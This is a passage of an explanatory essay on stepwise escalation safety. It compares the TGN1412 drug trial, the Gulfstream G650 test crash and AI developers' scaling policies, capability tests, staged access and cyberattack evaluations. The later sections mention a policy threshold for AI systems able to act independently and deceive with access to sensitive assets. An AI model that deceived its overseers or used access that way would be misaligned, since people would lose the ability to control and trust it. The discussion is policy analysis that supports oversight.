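The group adopted the industry task force's MABEL approach for setting the starting dose. It also wanted researchers and regulators to have access to unpublished results, because another company's failed trial might contain a warning. Chemistry World's *Experts release interim report on UK clinical trials* quotes a critic, Glover, who thought the group had concentrated on the science and that someone still urgently needed to investigate the trial itself.

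The Royal Statistical Society published 21 recommendations of its own in March 2007, several of which would have made a direct difference at Northwick Park. The Society said that researchers should justify the interval between participants, and that the protocol should state how long the laboratory results on which safety depends will take. A trial with even a remote foreseeable chance of a cytokine storm should take place only in a hospital with full specialist care. Lachmann noted that the men had not received a drug to block tumour necrosis factor, which might have helped if given as soon as symptoms appeared.

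The Society also wanted volunteers to know everything about a trial's design except who would receive the drug and who the placebo. As far as it could tell, nobody had told the men at Northwick Park that six of the eight would receive TGN1412. It wanted all healthy volunteers to be insured, which mattered more once the company responsible for the trial was insolvent.

In 2007 the European Medicines Agency drafted a guideline whose title, according to Hospital Pharmacy Europe, limited it to "potential high risk medicinal products". This raised the problem of deciding in advance which drugs those were. The US biotechnology trade group BIO (2007) suggested changes that would have made the definition of high risk less important. Later that year, the agency dropped the phrase from the title of the final version and asked researchers to look for sources of risk in every new drug, including how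 it works, what it acts on, and whether the animal tests are relevant to people. If there were grounds for concern, they were to set the first dose using MABEL and leave an adequate interval between dosing the first participants.

These rules addressed the faults of the TGN1412 trial more directly than those of the Rennes trial ten years later, in which the accident happened after several doses rather than at the first. The agency revised the guideline after Rennes, and the 2017 version covers repeated doses and later parts of the escalation in more detail. Much of the current European method for phase I trials is therefore a response to these two accidents.

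### Four separate faults

The first dose was clearly too high. All six volunteers who received it reacted, so the true rate of reactions at that dose is very likely to be at least 61%. Smaller steps later in the plan could not have helped, because nobody reached them. If TeGenero had started at 0.001 mg/kg and kept its planned proportional increases, the four doses would have given receptor occupancies of about 9, 33, 67 and 83%. An early sign, such as a mild fever or a modest rise in cytokines, might then have appeared before anyone became critically ill. But the second dose might also have caused a severe reaction, since nobody knew how steeply the effect rose with dose.

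TeGenero missed this error because it compared doses in milligrams per kilogram, and by that measure 0.1 looked tiny next to 50. Measured by occupancy, the same dose would have looked like nine-tenths of the maximum. Lachmann could not find any measurement of how strongly TGN1412 bound to human CD28, so it is unclear whether the planners had the Kd value that Sims later used. Either they had left out a routine laboratory test, or they had everything they needed to calculate occupancy in one line.

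The spacing between doses determined how many people the mistake harmed. If staff had waited two hours after dosing the first man, they would have seen headache or back pain before dosing the second, because all six men had at least one of these symptoms within 95 minutes. They might still have dismissed such common complaints. In five hours they would also have seen the fall in blood pressure, which was much harder to ignore, and in a full day the organ failure. Any of these intervals could have protected the other five men, but not the first.

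With the knowledge of the time, the planners could have corrected every fault except the animal model. If the monkeys had reacted as people did, their NOAEL would have been far lower, and the usual calculation would probably have produced a safer dose even if no one had considered occupancy. The other precautions are meant to protect volunteers when animals don't predict the human response. At Northwick Park, the dose, the choice of variable and the spacing all relied on the assumption that the monkeys did predict it, so every safeguard failed when that assumption proved wrong.

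### The return as TAB08

Lachmann thought it would be a pity if one trial ended all work on TGN1412, because the drug might still help patients under better-defined conditions. A Russian investor had bought the rights at the end of 2006, and the company TheraMAB later developed the drug under the name TAB08. *In or out of control*, a review of treatments that act on regulatory T cells, describes TAB08 as a further engineered version. But *Self-Recognition Sensitizes Mouse and Human Regulatory T Cells* and other accounts identify it as the same antibody with a new name. If that is right, the difference between the two trials came from how researchers used the drug, above all the dose.

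TheraMAB again tested the drug, TAB08, in healthy volunteers, at very low doses. According to *In or out of control*, their blood showed a release of interleukin-10, a cytokine that dampens inflammation and is a sign of active regulatory T cells. TeGenero had hoped for this response in 2006. Based on these results, researchers tried TAB08 in people with rheumatoid arthritis, first in a small early trial and then in a controlled phase II trial. The later trial was meant to test whether the drug relieves arthritis, which a rise in interleukin-10 does not show.

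The volunteer study suggests that regulatory T cells respond to lower doses of the antibody than those that trigger a cytokine storm. The useful doses were therefore far below 0.1 mg/kg, and TeGenero could not have tested them because its plan started at 0.1 mg/kg and only went up.

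## Who decides whether to take the next step in flight tests and phase I trials

Before each new step, someone has to judge whether the last result was good enough to continue. The people running the test understand the measurements best, but they also want to finish it. Flight testers and drug researchers therefore divide the decision among several people and settle as much of it as they can before the test begins.

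### From the test plan to the cockpit

The Air Force Test Center (2022), whose units include the test wing at Edwards, describes the US military version in its *Test Safety Review Policy*. The unit doing the test writes a test plan and a safety plan. The safety plan lists the hazards specific to that test and what the team will do about each. Its author signs it, along with a test safety officer, a pilot or engineer from the project, and the unit's commander or a senior deputy, when they think it is ready for review.

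A safety review board then examines the plan. Its members are independent of the test team and include technical experts and someone with operational experience. They can ask for more precautions, and they confirm or change the team's proposed risk level, which describes the risk that remains after all precautions are in place.

The board only advises, and an officer whose rank matches the risk level approves the test and must explicitly accept the remaining risk. In an earlier version of the procedure, a colonel could accept a low or medium risk, but only the general in charge of the test centre could accept a high one. The *412th Test Wing Test Safety Handbook* (Demsher, 2025) lists separate approval routes for the three risk levels at Edwards. It also cites a 2024 memorandum delegating the authority to approve high-risk tests, so the general may no longer have to sign each one.

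The team has to persuade a senior officer who probably knows less about flutter than the board's experts do, but who is further from the project and would have to answer for any accident. The 2022 policy discourages this officer from attending the board's meeting, presumably so that the reviewers can speak freely. Minor changes to the safety plan don't have to go back to the officer.

On the day of the flight, the crew works from test cards. Each card describes one manoeuvre in detail, including the starting speed, how hard to pull on the controls and when the manoeuvre ends. Hashii and Thompson recommend that the pilot and the control-room engineers rehearse the flight together in a simulator so that the engineers can see how this pilot actually flies the manoeuvre. They also warn that too many repeats tire and frustrate the pilot, which makes an accidental overload more likely.

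During the flight, the control room can clear the next test point or tell the pilot to stop. The pilot can also end the test alone, because US aviation rules make the pilot in command the final authority over the aircraft. The test therefore continues only if both agree. This works well when danger develops slowly, but once flutter had begun in a small test wing on NASA's F-15, the control room's call to abort could not save the wing.

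*Test Plan/Card Creation and Approval* describes an unnamed European aircraft manufacturer that adds a formal decision between flights. After each flight that opens a new part of the envelope, a group of five, three from the company and two from an air force test centre, reviews a special file of the data. If they are satisfied, the chairman takes their recommendation to the director of flight test, who decides whether to take the next step. Flights inside the opened envelope don't need the group's review unless something unexpected happens. The group can see what the aircraft actually did, while a board that meets only before the first flight has to rely on predictions.

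### The Gulfstream G650

On 2 April 2011, a Gulfstream G650 business jet crashed during a test take-off at Roswell, New Mexico, killing the two pilots and two engineers on board. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates such accidents in the United States, describes the months before the crash almost flight by flight in *Crash During Experimental Test Flight* (2012).

Gulfstream had guaranteed that the jet could take off in about 6,000 feet. To do this with one engine out, the jet needed a low V₂, the target speed at a height of 35 feet, because a lower V₂ means a shorter take-off. Gulfstream chose the lowest V₂ that the regulations allowed, 13% above the reference stall speed. It then worked backwards to the speeds for raising the nose and leaving the ground, using speed differences from an older model. The V₂ for the conditions of the last flight was 135 knots. After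 the accident, Gulfstream recalculated it with a simulation of the whole take-off and got 150 knots.

The jet kept exceeding its target speed at 35 feet, and Gulfstream attributed this to the pilots' technique. In February 2011, a team spent a day trying different ways to raise the nose. An abrupt pull of 70 to 75 pounds on the control column worked best, and regulations allowed no more than 75. The aircraft was still about 3 knots too fast, when the test plan allowed an error of only 2. The engineer in charge of the take-off tests said that pulling harder would make things worse. The test pilot agreed, "unless you make your V2 faster", but nobody formally considered his suggestion to raise V2, the target speed.

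#### Two earlier warnings

A wing stalls when its angle of attack becomes so high that the air no longer flows smoothly over it. Near the ground, this happens at a lower angle than it does higher up. Gulfstream knew about this effect but underestimated it.

On 16 November 2010, during a test of the lowest speed at which the jet could leave the ground, the pilot raised the nose 3 degrees too far and the aircraft rolled 8 degrees to the right. The other pilot pushed the nose down and they climbed away safely. The team decided that raising the nose too far had caused the roll, and repeated the test immediately. At a briefing later that month, the pilot showed colleagues data in which the angle of attack peaked at 11.5 degrees, below the 12.2 degrees at which Gulfstream expected a stall. Nobody at the briefing asked whether the wing had stalled early.

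On 14 March 2011, the aircraft rolled 8 degrees to the right again, this time on a take-off with one engine at idle. While still in the cockpit, the pilots attributed the roll to a stall. The engineer in charge was also worried about a stall, but the data showed an angle of attack of 11.5 degrees, and he expected no stall below 13. He and the senior test pilot therefore ruled out a stall and blamed a sideways disturbance, made worse because the system that damps such motion was off. Analysis after the accident showed that the wing had stalled at 11 degrees, so the roll was evidence against the prediction they had used to rule out a stall.

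The team suspended take-offs with one engine at idle, but only until the damping system was working again. The US Naval Test Pilot School teaches that testing should stop after an unexpected result until someone has analysed and explained it. Gulfstream had an explanation both times, but no procedure that required senior engineers to check it.

The company's safety review board had met in October 2010 to discuss the test plan. About 30 Gulfstream staff attended, including all four people who later died. The board did not meet again after either roll. The director of flight test, one of the board's chairmen, heard about the March roll only a few days before the accident. The vice president in charge of the G650 programme had not heard about either roll.

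Meanwhile, the engineers had made the stall warning come later. The stick shaker vibrates the control column when the aircraft is close to a stall. In early March, they raised its setting because it kept interrupting test runs, so on the last flight it would vibrate at 12.3 degrees instead of 11.6. On 24 March, the engineer in charge also reduced his estimate of how much the ground lowers the stall angle, from 2 degrees to 1.6. The real figure for that flap setting was up to about 3.25.

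#### Pressure to keep flying

Gulfstream had publicly committed to having the jet certified by the third quarter of 2011. If the jet was not certified by 28 September, it would also have to meet newer safety requirements. The FAA asked the company in July 2010 to adjust the schedule for delays. On 31 March 2011, two days before the crash, the agency called the schedule overly aggressive. One engineer recalled telling senior managers that the plan left no room for problems, and said the managers were willing to accept the risk. The head of the department responsible for the aerodynamics expected delays, but said managers had avoided moving the date because people would then "take it a little bit easier".

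The same engineer planned the take-off tests, ran them, analysed the data and wrote the reports, although a company manual from the 1990s had divided this work between different people. He finished a draft report on the November tests about a week before the accident. The draft contained data that could have shown the target speeds were too low, but the group that calculated those speeds had not seen the draft.

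Gulfstream accepted full responsibility for the accident but denied that schedule pressure had contributed, which the NTSB disputed. The speeds were based on a mistaken assumption made before these flights, so a later deadline would not have prevented the mistake, but it would have given people more time to find it.

#### The last twelve take-offs

The day before the accident, the engineer in charge told the crew to raise the nose to 9 degrees above the horizontal, and to abandon the take-off if the nose reached 11 degrees early on. The 11-degree limit was not on the test cards. Gulfstream's pilots and engineers also differed on how long the 9-degree target applied, since the nose had to go higher once the aircraft was climbing.

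Five people followed the tests from a trailer near the runway, but none of them had the job of watching this limit. The head of the performance group, who was in the trailer, assumed that the engineer in charge, who was on the aircraft, was watching it. That engineer was also running the tests and monitoring the flight control system, because the other engineer on board had never taken part in these tests.

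On each of the first 11 take-offs, the aircraft was 4 to 12 knots too fast when it reached 35 feet. To reduce the speed, the captain held the nose at 9 degrees for less and less time before raising it further. This was in effect an escalation, although nobody had planned it as one or decided how large the steps should be. On the tenth take-off, the nose reached 11 degrees about half a second after the aircraft left the ground. An engineer in the trailer said this was a little high. The captain replied that he had not paused for long because he was trying to reach the target speed, and the tests continued.

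On the twelfth take-off, he did not pause at all. The right wing stalled at 11.2 degrees, a fifth of a second after the last wheels left the runway. The stick shaker came on 1.7 seconds later. Its earlier setting of 11.6 degrees would also have been too high to warn the crew before the stall. The right wingtip hit the runway less than half a second after the shaker came on. The jet slid off the side of the runway and struck a concrete structure, which ruptured a fuel tank. All four people on board survived the impact but died from smoke and burns.

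The captain's first response to the warning was correct. The second warning came 1.3 seconds after the first, and the NTSB thinks it highly unlikely that any control input from that point could have prevented the crash. The right to end a test was of almost no use once the wing had stalled. Someone would have had to use it between take-offs, when the aircraft seemed to be flying well and was only a few knots too fast.

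### Who decides in a drug trial

The sponsor, usually the company developing the drug, writes the protocol and is responsible for identifying the risks. The investigator, the doctor in charge at the trial site, can stop giving the drug to a volunteer. In an emergency, the investigator can find out without asking the sponsor whether the volunteer received the drug or the placebo. A safety review committee examines the results between cohorts and either decides whether to raise the dose or advises on it.

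The ethics committee and the regulator are outside the trial. Broadly, the ethics committee considers whether it is acceptable to ask people to take part, and the regulator considers whether the evidence supports the plan. They normally approve the whole escalation before it starts and don't vote on each dose. They become involved again if the sponsor wants to make a substantial change or reports a serious reaction that is unexpected given what is known about the drug.

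The EMA wants the protocol to name the members of the safety review committee and state what they decide and how each is related to the sponsor. Before each higher dose, it also requires written conclusions that include a record of the quality checks on the data. That record makes it harder to raise the dose while an important result is missing or unchecked.

The guidance on outside reviewers is weaker. Sponsors should consider including independent experts, but apparently do not have to. These experts should be "at least" external to the study, so an employee of the sponsor who works on other drugs might qualify.

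### When dosing has to stop

The EMA sets two minimum stopping rules for trials in healthy volunteers. Dosing stops if one person has a serious adverse reaction, or if two people in the same cohort have severe reactions, even in different parts of the body. A reaction is serious if it has consequences such as death, a threat to life or a stay in hospital. Severity means intensity, so a very bad headache that passes without treatment can be severe without being serious.

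If six people receive the drug and each has the same independent chance of a reaction, the rules would stop dosing this often:

| True rate of the reaction | At least one serious reaction | At least two severe reactions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 11% |
| 20% | 74% | 34% |
| 50% | 98% | 89% |

A dose that causes severe reactions in one person in five would therefore get past the second rule about two times out of three. This is one reason the agency also asks researchers to consider rules that take account of moderate reactions. Researchers should also compare each person's results with their earlier measurements, because a result can change a lot and still be within the normal range.

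Both rules count only events that are at least possibly related to the drug, so someone has to judge whether each event qualifies. If one volunteer has a severe headache and another vomits repeatedly, dosing stops unless the investigator decides that the vomiting was caused by something the volunteer ate. The word "possibly" makes it harder to dismiss an event, but people who want the trial to continue may still make the decision. In the Rennes trial, investigators later disagreed about whether the trial team had recognised a possible link to the drug before giving the other volunteers another dose.

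A stopping rule must also specify whether the halt is temporary or final. Protocols need rules for stopping a single volunteer, the rest of a cohort, the next dose, the next part of the trial and the trial as a whole. These can be separate rules or one rule that clearly covers every case. Researchers can't repeat a dose that has met a rule for stopping the escalation, so they can't use another cohort to check whether the reaction was due to chance.

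The protocol can permit some changes in advance. For others, the sponsor needs approval for a substantial amendment:

| Decision | What the protocol can allow | What needs a substantial amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Time for reviewing a cohort | A longer review, within a stated limit | Any shorter review before a higher dose |
| Exposure | Anything up to the stated maximum | Going above the maximum |
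| Tests on volunteers | Changing their timing within stated limits | Changing it beyond those limits |
| Additional cohorts | Optional cohorts that the protocol describes and justifies | Cohorts outside the protocol's criteria |
| Restarting after a halt | A restart that fully meets the conditions in the stopping rule | Any other restart |

The protocol can allow too much escalation if its original maximum or its conditions for restarting were poorly chosen, because the regulator approved them in advance.

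### How the arrangements compare

The Air Force procedure and the European drug guideline have more in common with each other than either has with Gulfstream's tests in 2011:

| | Air Force flight tests | The G650 take-off tests | First-in-human trials under the European guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the rules fixed beforehand? | Yes, in the safety plan and on test cards | Partly. The crew heard the 11-degree limit at a briefing | Yes, in the protocol |
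| Who can stop alone? | The pilot. The control room can also call a stop | The pilot. Nobody in the trailer had the job of watching the limit | The investigator or sponsor. A volunteer can also leave |
| Who must agree to go on? | The review board and approving officer before testing, then the pilot and control room | In practice, the people on board | The decision-makers named in the protocol, in writing |
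| How independent are the reviewers? | Outside the test team but inside the government | Company managers and staff, including the test team | The regulator and ethics committee are independent. Outside experts on the safety review committee are optional |

Drug trials have stricter rules for continuing than flight tests, which makes sense because a volunteer can't reverse a dose and may react days later. A pilot and control room often have to decide within seconds, so requiring written conclusions before every test point would be impractical. But Gulfstream had days or weeks to investigate after the rolls in November and March, and could have written down its conclusions before the next test point.

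### Does independence help?

Two of Gulfstream's earlier jets, the GIV and the GV, had also rolled unexpectedly during take-off tests, and the company investigated thoroughly both times. It found that the GIV's wing had stalled near the ground, and it developed parts to slow the spread of the stall. The FAA took part in the GIV and GV flights, which were certification tests, but had no formal authority over the G650 flights, which were development tests. Gulfstream's chief test pilot thought that the FAA's presence might explain why the company investigated the earlier incidents more thoroughly.

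Another explanation is that people may investigate more carefully when something has gone visibly wrong. The GIV's wingtip had hit the runway and the GV had landed hard, but neither of the G650's earlier rolls ended in a wingtip strike or a hard landing.

FAA staff also attended the safety review board's meetings for the G650 programme, and Gulfstream would have needed the FAA's agreement before the certification flights. Gulfstream rated the take-offs with one engine at idle as high-risk, but did not list a stall or roll close to the ground among the hazards, despite what had happened to the GIV and GV. The FAA recognised that the schedule was unrealistic, but could only complain about it.

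Outside experts can also make the same mistake as the people whose work they review. In 2007, an engineer at another manufacturer published a paper that made the same assumption about lift near the ground that probably misled Gulfstream's engineer. A reviewer who had read it might have accepted the Gulfstream engineer's prediction. Similarly, an independent regulator and ethics committee both approved the TGN1412 drug trial.

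Insiders in the G650 programme also noticed that something was wrong. A test pilot suggested raising the target speed, the crew in March suspected a stall, and an engineer in the trailer said that the nose was too high. None of these observations led to a halt and a proper analysis. An independent reviewer, even one who knew no more aerodynamics than the team, could have helped by refusing to accept an untested prediction as proof that the wing had not stalled.

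These cases are weak evidence that independence helps by itself. They support the narrower claim that tests should stop after an unexpected result until someone outside the team has checked the explanation. That person needs access to the measurements and the power to delay the next step. Even this narrower claim is based on only a few accidents, and accident reports rarely mention the times a team made a good decision without outside help.

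Reviewers also need to know enough about the project to ask useful questions. Hashii and Thompson suggest that test teams discuss what they have learned with a moderator who is familiar with the project but not emotionally invested in it. Inside a company, that person also needs to be able to raise concerns without going through the managers responsible for the schedule.

Gulfstream had abolished the post of chief safety officer in 2002 because, according to a senior vice president, there was not enough work. After the accident, it appointed a safety officer who reports directly to the company's president. It also decided to stop tests if the aircraft behaved differently from the simulation and the team could not immediately identify and correct the cause. Gulfstream raised the target speeds, adopted a gentler way of raising the nose and increased engine thrust by 5%, and it kept its guarantee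 of a 6,000-foot take-off. The FAA certified the G650 in September 2012, about a year later than planned.

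## What AI developers raise, and by how much: compute, capability and access

The Gulfstream crew escalated without planning to, because nobody was tracking the quantity that was increasing. AI developers run a similar risk because they can raise at least five quantities, and one may rise sharply while the others stay the same.

Developers train an AI model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, its weights, while it processes text and other data. Training compute is the number of calculations this takes. Effective compute also counts improvements in algorithms. If a company triples its training compute and finds a method that gets the same result with a third of the compute, effective compute rises ninefold. Capability is what the trained model can do, as far as tests can show. Besides compute and capability, developers raise how much the model may do on its own and how many people can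 use it.

| Quantity | When the developer knows it | How the developer can lower it again |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Go back to an older model |
| Effective compute | Roughly, during training | Go back to an older model |
| Measured capability | After testing | Go back to an older model, or block some uses |
| Autonomy and tools | When granting permissions | Withdraw the permissions |
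| Number of users | When granting access | Withdraw access, unless someone else has a copy of the weights |

*Responsible Scaling*, by Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, defines responsible capability scaling as setting out progressively higher risk levels, "roughly corresponding to model size or capabilities", with stricter precautions at each. In 2023 it seemed reasonable to treat size and capability as nearly the same.

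### Testing at every fourfold increase

Anthropic (2023), which makes the Claude models, promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and also every three months. The three-monthly tests were meant to catch gains from better tools and from fine-tuning, which is smaller-scale training after the main run.

The company also aimed for tests that would give a warning while effective compute was still a sixth of the dangerous level. This sixfold gap is larger than the fourfold step between tests, so at least one test falls inside it. Suppose the warning appears at 100 units and the danger begins at 600. A test at 99 units gives no warning, but the next test, at 396, gives one before the model reaches the dangerous level.

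The remaining factor of about 1.5 gives staff time to finish testing while training continues. For example, a training run that uses compute at a constant rate and reaches 400 units on day 60 will reach 600 on day 90, which gives staff a month to finish. Anthropic expected that more dangerous models might need a test at every doubling of compute, or a margin larger than 1.5.

The arithmetic works only if the gap really is a factor of 6. Looking back after a year, Anthropic (2026) admits on its policy page that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this gap, and that its methods could not predict it with confidence. It relied on rough predictions instead, and thought the risk was minimal because capability was then improving fairly smoothly as models grew.

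Some of the tests had also left out basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. In the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of the company's stress-testing team calls the underestimate significant but says it didn't matter because the models were far below the thresholds, an argument that holds only while models stay far below them.

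### From a number to a judgement

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the fourfold trigger but extended the three months to six. The company had completed one round of tests three days late and wanted to avoid rushing future rounds. It measured the gains from fine-tuning in calendar time because it had no better way to estimate them. If a model was just below a threshold, the officer responsible for the policy could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase. Flight testers similarly take smaller steps near a predicted boundary.

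Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Under version 3.4 (2026), in force since July, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. If it decides that certain risks from a model used only by its own staff are significantly greater than before, it has 30 days to publish.

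Anthropic says it is less specific because it cannot yet say in advance which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. That is probably true, and a precise rule based on a poor measure can give false confidence. Still, an outsider with the company's records could check whether effective compute had risen fourfold, while the judgment that a model is significantly more capable is a matter of opinion and is made by the company itself.

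OpenAI and Google DeepMind also base their safeguards on capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further precautions. Under this approach, a larger training run matters because of what the resulting model can do.

### How compute came apart from capability

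The research group Epoch AI found that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. A developer that tested only when raw training compute increased would have had no reason to test GPT-5.

One explanation is reinforcement learning. A model first learns to predict text in pre-training, traditionally the largest stage of training. In reinforcement learning, it then attempts problems, for example in math or programming, a computer or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. A developer can therefore improve a model's problem-solving without enlarging pre-training.

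Effective compute is meant to account for better methods, but how well it does so depends on when the developer measures it. In 2024, Anthropic defined it by the performance of a pre-trained model and planned to track it during pre-training. Gains from reinforcement learning come later, so the fourfold trigger could miss them. The six-month limit would still cover them eventually, but a developer could release several improved versions before then.

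A model can also perform better without more training if it does more computation while answering. It can write out a long chain of reasoning, or try a problem many times. Suppose it solves a problem on 10% of attempts and can identify a correct answer. With 20 independent attempts, its chance of solving the problem is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. A customer who uses more computation than the testers did may therefore get more from the model, so a test result applies only up to the amount of computation the testers used.

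What a model can do also depends on the software around it. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reports two scores for the model on the same day. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task. A test that finds no problems with one software setup therefore doesn't clear the model for use with the other, just as a flight test with one load of fuel and payload doesn't clear an aircraft to fly with a different load.

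### Permissions as a separate step

A company can raise the risk from an existing model by letting it do more. If a chatbot writes a harmful command, a person still has to run it, but an agent, which is a model that can use tools and carry out a series of actions, may run the command itself.

Developers can expand a model's access in stages, for instance by letting it first read files, then edit them, and then run programs without asking. They can also increase the length of the tasks it does alone. In 2024, Anthropic used software tasks that take a person two to eight hours as an early checkpoint. A model that could do a wide range of them would have needed more thorough tests, though it would not yet have crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research.

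One of the thresholds in the 2026 policy depends partly on use. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to act independently and deceive. A company could therefore reach it by connecting a model it has already tested to more of its systems. Anthropic's risk reports must also cover any internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research.

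According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. The first large group of users of a dangerous model may therefore be other programs inside the company, long before the model is available to the public. A plan whose first step is public release omits this stage.

### Why compute is still useful

Before training begins, a developer has to decide how much computation to buy. It can measure a model's capability only once the model exists, and by then someone could steal it. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would respond to a model that had already passed the next danger level by locking down access to the weights and considering whether to delete them. Tests during training can give an earlier warning, but they may underestimate a model that has not yet had its final fine-tuning.

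Compute is also hard to underestimate by accident. Staff may ask the wrong questions and miss a skill that a model has, and Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that no test could place a true upper limit on capability. Computers leave records of how long they ran, so a company can't accidentally overlook half of its own training run, although it could hide the records.

Governments may find compute easier to control for the same reason. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that governments could enforce a temporary halt in capability by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run existing models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would rather block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He would leave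 a qualified agency to set the thresholds and has not proposed any values himself.

It seems a mistake to choose only one measure, because developers can use compute to decide when to test and capability to decide whether to continue. Flight engineers similarly set test points by dynamic pressure and then measure the vibration at each one. The compute total would need to include reinforcement learning and computation at answer time as well as pre-training.

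A prediction connects the two, as in flight testing. If a developer expects a larger model to complete 20 to 30% of a set of dangerous tasks and it completes 45%, the developer has reason to stop and find the error, even if the danger threshold is 60%. In 2023 Anthropic promised to make internal forecasts before each training run, but described them as information for executives and the board rather than commitments.

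### How far capability moved between tests

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models on a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

These figures measure different things, since a model can get halfway on average without ever finishing. Ten attempts are also few, and the true completion rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65%. But the difference matters if the serious harm comes only at the end of the attack. Suppose all 32 steps are equally hard, and one failure ends the attempt:

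| Success rate on each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

Raising the success rate on individual steps from 90 to 98% makes a completed attack about 15 times as likely. As with a drug that has a steep dose-response curve, a small increase produces a much larger effect. Testers who record only completed attacks would see almost no successes at 90%, so they should also record how far each attempt gets.

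Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even further. The best model scored 0.5% when the foundation released the test in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra's like-for-like score in September was 62.7%. The rise took less than six months, but it spans models from two companies and doesn't show how much one training run contributed.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, looks much steadier than ARC-AGI-3. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index rises by about 14 to 15 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. At that rate, the index would have risen by only six or seven points while the best score on ARC-AGI-3 went from almost zero to more than 50%.

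The two findings are compatible. Test scores often follow an S-shaped curve, like the one for receptor occupancy. If a model's underlying ability rises in equal steps, its score on one test might go from 0.2% to 2%, 12%, 50% and then 88%. The index could rise steadily while the score on that test made two small gains and then two very large ones.

A test of a single dangerous skill is more relevant to planning a safe step than an average across many skills. The average can hide a sudden gain in one skill, just as a cohort's average drug exposure can hide one volunteer with a very high level. ARC-AGI-3 does not test dangerous skills, so the jump in its scores is only indirect evidence about risk. The cyberattack simulation is more direct evidence, though a simulated network may be easier to attack than a real one with people defending it.

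Anthropic's view of sudden changes seems to have become more cautious. In 2024, the company accepted a poorly measured gap because improvement was fairly smooth. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" as a limitation of its risk assessment. If capabilities can change this way, the effect of a fourfold increase in compute may range from small to very large.

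### When the steps come faster

Since November 2026, much of the discussion has been about the rate of improvement. Under Anthropic's policy, AI has dramatically accelerated research if the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and if automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In the policy's example, ordinary progress raises effective compute ninefold in a year. At twice that rate, a year brings two years of progress, so effective compute rises 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

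The old fourfold trigger would require a test about every 7.6 months at the ordinary rate and every 3.8 months at the doubled rate. A six-month interval between reports would allow a threefold increase at the ordinary rate, but at the doubled rate it would allow a ninefold increase, which is more than the sixfold gap in the 2023 policy. A fixed calendar interval can therefore become too long if the rate rises.

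METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. METR found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. She had colleagues on the METR investigation but did not take part in it.

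Four days later, on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on its current models. A document from the day before said that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had not met the threshold, although the company was uncertain. Acting on a forecast is sensible here because, if Anthropic waited until a model had clearly doubled the rate of progress, that model might already be helping to build the next one.

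Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes that a developer work out how fast it can safely advance with its current procedures, and commit to going no faster. The commitment would not apply if keeping it meant falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also argues for slowing the pace of improvement. In November he compared the situation to a driver who used to go at 60 miles an hour, could now go at 200 and chooses 90. On that comparison, the steps would still come 50% faster than before.

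### Astra's staged release

OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Two days later it began giving access to a limited set of organisations. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI said that paying ChatGPT subscribers and software developers would get the model "over the coming days".

OpenAI also made the public version refuse advanced cybersecurity requests, while a small group of testers can use the model's full cybersecurity abilities. It plans to widen this group and relax the restrictions through a programme called Daybreak. So the release had two escalation variables, the number of users and the range of tasks the model would do for them.

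Anthropic had described a similar arrangement in 2023, in which a few vetted researchers might use potentially harmful biology capabilities for work on cancer. Expanding access has a clear advantage over raising a drug dose, because a company can withdraw access within minutes. Withdrawal stops further use, but it can't undo an attack or make anyone forget what they have learned. If the developer publishes the weights, it can't withdraw access at all.

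The first group of users may reveal technical faults and accidents, but is unlikely to reveal much about deliberate misuse. Suppose one member of the public in 100,000 would use a model for a serious attack. A random group of 1,000 users would have about a 1% chance of including such a person, while a million users would include about ten. Early users are also vetted, so they are even less likely to attack anyone. The first volunteer in a drug trial is supposed to resemble the rest of the cohort, but an AI developer chooses its first users because they differ from later ones.

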